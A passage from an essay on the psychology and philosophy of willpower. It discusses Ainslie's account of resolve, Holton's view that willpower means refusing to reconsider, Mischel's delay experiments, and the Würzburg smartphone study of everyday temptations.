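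Ainslie thinks a good habit is usually the result of successful resolve, whereas some psychologists recommend habit as an easier alternative to willpower. He contrasts a good habit with a routine that a man can vary at any time without consequences, such as the order in which he puts on his clothes. If the man also runs every morning, missing a day because of a storm does little harm, but skipping a few runs because he doesn't feel like it may end the habit. A rule that someone never breaks can eventually become effortless. Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath reported no urge to smoke then, though they had strong urges on other days.

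In *Resolve is always effortful*, one of 26 commentaries published with the article, Massin and Gauchot (2021) accept the distinction between resolve and suppression but argue that resolve always takes effort. They think the supposed exceptions are habits produced by earlier resolve. If they are right, Helen has to subtract the effort from the value of abstaining. Over four evenings, abstaining is worth only 3.3 units more than drinking, so subtracting 4 units for effort would be enough to make her drink.

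Other commentators thought that Ainslie had left something out. Juan Pablo Bermúdez objected that Ainslie does not explain how people pick the right method for each situation, an ability Bermúdez attributes to tactical skill. Metcalfe and Jacobs, in *Stress and imagining future selves*, argued that resolve depends on being able to imagine our future selves. If Helen were too upset to imagine next week, she could hardly be moved by the thought of feeling well then.

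Some commentators suggested that other models could explain the same behaviour without hyperbolic discounting of delay itself. Ainslie (2021), in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, mentions two, one based on risk and the other on separate "hot" and "cold" systems for valuing rewards.

The risk model is somewhat plausible, because a reward promised for next week may never arrive. If a man doesn't know how great the daily risk is, averaging over the possibilities can produce exactly the hyperbolic formula. But he would also learn from waiting. Suppose someone has promised him £60 in three days or £100 in four, and k starts at 1. If the offer still stands after three days, he has reason to think it fairly safe. In the simplest version of the model, k will have fallen to a quarter, so the £100 is now worth £80 to him and he will still choose it over the £60. Risk could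 therefore explain why people discount hyperbolically when they compare offers, but not why they abandon a plan at the last moment.

On the other model, a hot system gives great weight to whatever is close. This fits Helen's case well, because the sight of the bottle may arouse a craving. Ainslie objects that people also put off dull tasks and can be impatient about money that is months away, and arousal is unlikely to explain either.

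### Refusing to reconsider

Ainslie describes resolve as giving Helen more to weigh, but Holton argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that people use willpower mainly to avoid weighing things up again. He defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat desires that people expect to have later. A woman who decides on Sunday to work on Thursday evening has made a resolution if she expects to be tempted by something else then. She is weak-willed if she unreasonably gives up her resolution because of that temptation.

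Holton distinguishes between rehearsing a resolution and reconsidering it. A person rehearses a resolution if she reminds herself of what she decided, and perhaps why. She reconsiders it if she treats the question as open, which Holton thinks is dangerous because the temptation may then affect her judgement. She can't forget the resolution either, because she has to notice if she is about to break it.

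Holton suggests that we can refrain from reconsidering a resolution because reconsidering takes several steps, and we can stop before finishing them. For the same reason, we can easily obey an instruction not to multiply two large numbers. He grants that if someone tells us not to think of the number two, we will almost certainly think of it. Similarly, the woman may be unable to keep the thought of going out from occurring to her, but she can refrain from working out who will be there and how late she could start work tomorrow.

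Holton finds support in Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. A child could ring a bell at any time to get one cookie, or wait for an adult to return and get two. Children who could see either reward were much worse at waiting than those who could see neither. The successful ones sometimes quietly reminded themselves that they were waiting for two cookies, but mostly they covered their eyes, sang, or made up games with their hands and feet, and one fell asleep. Holton thinks that seeing the cookies made children reconsider, but it may also simply have made them hungrier.

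Alcoholics Anonymous seems to recommend something close to what Holton warns against. In another commentary on Ainslie's article, Pamela Acquaro and Richard Sosis describe a technique called "playing the tape through". An alcoholic who craves a drink imagines the whole course of a relapse, from the first sip to the hospital or the police station. She then imagines staying sober in the same detail and compares the two. To do this, she has to consider drinking as an option.

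The two recommendations may suit different temptations. Holton cites research in which thinking about the benefits of holding out made people more likely to give in, but only if those benefits were roughly comparable to the temptation. When the benefits were much larger, thinking about them seemed to help. An alcoholic who expects to lose her job if she has one drink may do well to think about that, whereas someone deciding between one cookie and two would do better to distract themselves by singing.

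Holton believes that willpower can let people keep a resolution despite strong contrary desires, and that it is a separate ability, not just a strong intention. He points out that reformed alcoholics are more likely to relapse when depressed, anxious or tired. These conditions make it harder to keep resolutions of every kind, and he thinks it simpler to suppose that they weaken a single ability than that they strengthen every temptation separately. However, Byrnes's penalty on concentration would have the same broad effect without involving a separate ability.

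A person can refuse to reconsider without acting on a weaker desire. Suppose the woman's motivation to work has a strength of 7. Her desire to go out has a strength of 6, but it would rise to 9 if she thought about the evening in detail. If she refuses to think about it, the desire stays at 6 and she acts on her stronger motivation to work. But if the desire is already at 9, we still have to explain what moves her to refuse, which is the puzzle of synchronic self-control again.

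### How often do people resist temptation?

Laboratory experiments can't measure how often people face such conflicts. Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, studied them as they happened by giving smartphones to adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, nearly three quarters of them students. Seven times a day for a week, the phone prompted participants to report whether they had a desire or had had one in the past half-hour. The 205 participants with usable data described 7,827 desires, more than a quarter of them for food.

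The participants rated each desire's strength from 0 to 7, where 7 meant "irresistible", and its conflict with their goals from 0 to 4. They also reported whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it, even to a small extent.

About 47 per cent of the desires conflicted with a goal at least slightly. People tried to resist 42 per cent of their desires and acted on 48 per cent overall. They acted on 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist, compared with 70 per cent of the rest.

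The difference of 53 percentage points may overstate what resistance achieves. People who try to resist usually have a stronger reason not to act, and that reason might have stopped some of them without any effort. Hofmann and colleagues did find that, once they accounted for resistance, the degree of conflict made almost no difference to what people did. But people often answered after the event, and someone who had not eaten the cake may have been more willing to say that they had resisted it.

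*Willpower is overrated*, another commentary on Ainslie, notes that success rates vary considerably between studies of daily life. In one study, people succeeded less than half the time when they tried to resist. Success also varies with the temptation. According to Chicago Booth Review, the Würzburg participants failed almost half the time when they tried not to watch television or use the internet.

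Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) reported from the same data that people were less successful at resisting a desire if they had already resisted others often or recently that day. They took this as evidence of ego depletion, though the large laboratory replications have since found little or no such effect. Another possible explanation is that some days are harder than others. A tired student at a party will face many temptations and may give in to the later ones because the party is getting better, even if her willpower is intact.

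### Does avoiding temptation work better?

Hofmann and colleagues measured self-control with a questionnaire and found that people with high scores tried to resist about 35 per cent of their desires, compared with 42 per cent for people with low scores, and were no more successful when they tried. This suggests that people with good self-control are not simply better at resisting. People with high scores also had slightly weaker desires and less conflict between their desires and their goals. They acted on their desires about as often as anyone else, perhaps because they mostly had desires that they could satisfy without regret.

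The researchers concluded that these people avoid temptation in the first place. To check whether these people were just less troubled by the same desires, they asked 69 others how problematic each kind of desire would be for the average person. Participants with high scores had fewer desires of the problematic kinds, although the correlation was only -0.20. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) also challenges the idea that such people are unusually disciplined in resisting temptation. It cites an experiment in which people with more self-control ate more unhealthy snacks after a task that required self-control.

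However, the Würzburg study did not observe anyone avoiding a temptation. Someone who has never much liked alcohol will have few conflicts about it, and may give himself a high score for self-control because he rarely drinks too much. His results would look the same as those of a man who wanted to drink but carefully stayed out of bars.

There is better evidence that the company people keep matters. Participants tried to resist a desire 28 per cent of the time when others were already doing what they wanted to do, compared with 38 per cent when others were not. They were also more likely to act on the desire when others were doing so, even if they tried to resist it. A smoker who goes to the cinema instead of the bar therefore avoids both the sight of cigarettes and the company of people smoking.

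*Willpower is overrated* adds that at least one study found little connection between regularly resisting temptation and doing well in the longer run. But people who resist often may do so because they have many temptations, and they might have done worse without resisting. *Self-control in daily life*, which also used experience sampling, found that different strategies for resisting desires worked about equally well and that using several worked especially well. So which strategy people use may matter less than having more than one available.

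Avoiding a temptation can itself take willpower. The smoker may have to turn down her friends on Tuesday and ignore their messages on Friday. Irving, Bridges and colleagues (2022) found in *Will-powered* that people count only resistance to a present temptation as self-control. According to Rutgers University, their participants read stories about a character called Mo, who was trying to avoid things such as coffee, junk food and social media. In the final experiment, the participants' judgement depended on whether the person used willpower when she started to carry out her plan and when she followed it through.

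These findings concern what people mean by self-control, not what works. A woman who stops smoking by moving to a town where she knows no smokers has still stopped, even if nobody would praise her willpower. But the findings do suggest being cautious about research that attributes success to avoidance, since some of the people who avoided temptation may have needed willpower to do it.

### What can ratings of desire show?

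In the Würzburg study, which Mele cites, people usually succeeded when they tried to resist desires they had rated "irresistible". Even if those ratings were accurate, this would not show that weaker desires had defeated stronger ones, because the study did not compare the strengths of the opposing motives. Participants rated the importance of their goals from 0 to 4, on a different scale from their desires. A desire to sleep that scored 7 may have lost to a desire to pass an exam that would have scored 9.

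The ratings may also reflect how intense a desire feels more than how strongly it motivates. Chicago Booth Review reports that the urges to smoke and drink were rated the weakest of all the types of desire in the study, even though tobacco and alcohol are addictive. If smokers hardly notice an urge that makes them smoke twenty cigarettes a day, their ratings will underestimate its strength.

Still, the ratings predicted behaviour when people tried to resist. In those cases, they acted on about 11 per cent of desires they rated 1 and 26 per cent of those they rated 7. When they did not try to resist, the strength of the desire made no difference. The low-influence picture can easily explain this. If little counts against a desire, even a weak one is enough to produce action, as when Byrnes has a footstool beside him, and greater strength matters only when something opposes the desire. But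 defenders of the override picture would also expect strong desires to be harder to resist.

Another result bears on Sripada's claim that a temptation doesn't count in the decision whether to start resisting it. People were about as likely to resist strong desires as weak ones. If a desire counted against resisting it, we might expect people to resist strong desires less often. But people might also have resisted weak desires less often because weak desires often need no resisting, and the two effects could cancel out.

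Hofmann and colleagues point out that this result also doesn't support the idea that people resist desires by weakening them, since the desires they resisted were not rated lower. But participants rated each desire only once. Someone who lowered her desire for a cigarette from 6 to 3 by thinking about her lungs may have reported the 6. The researchers suggest that future studies track how the strength of a desire changes.

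Alcohol comes closest to the pill that weakens Sally's control without changing what she wants. When participants were very drunk, trying to resist reduced the chance that they would act on a desire only from 66 to 55 per cent. Unlike the pill, alcohol also seemed to strengthen their desires, which they rated at 4.85 on average, compared with 4.11 when sober. They may have given in because their control was weaker, because their desires were stronger, or both.
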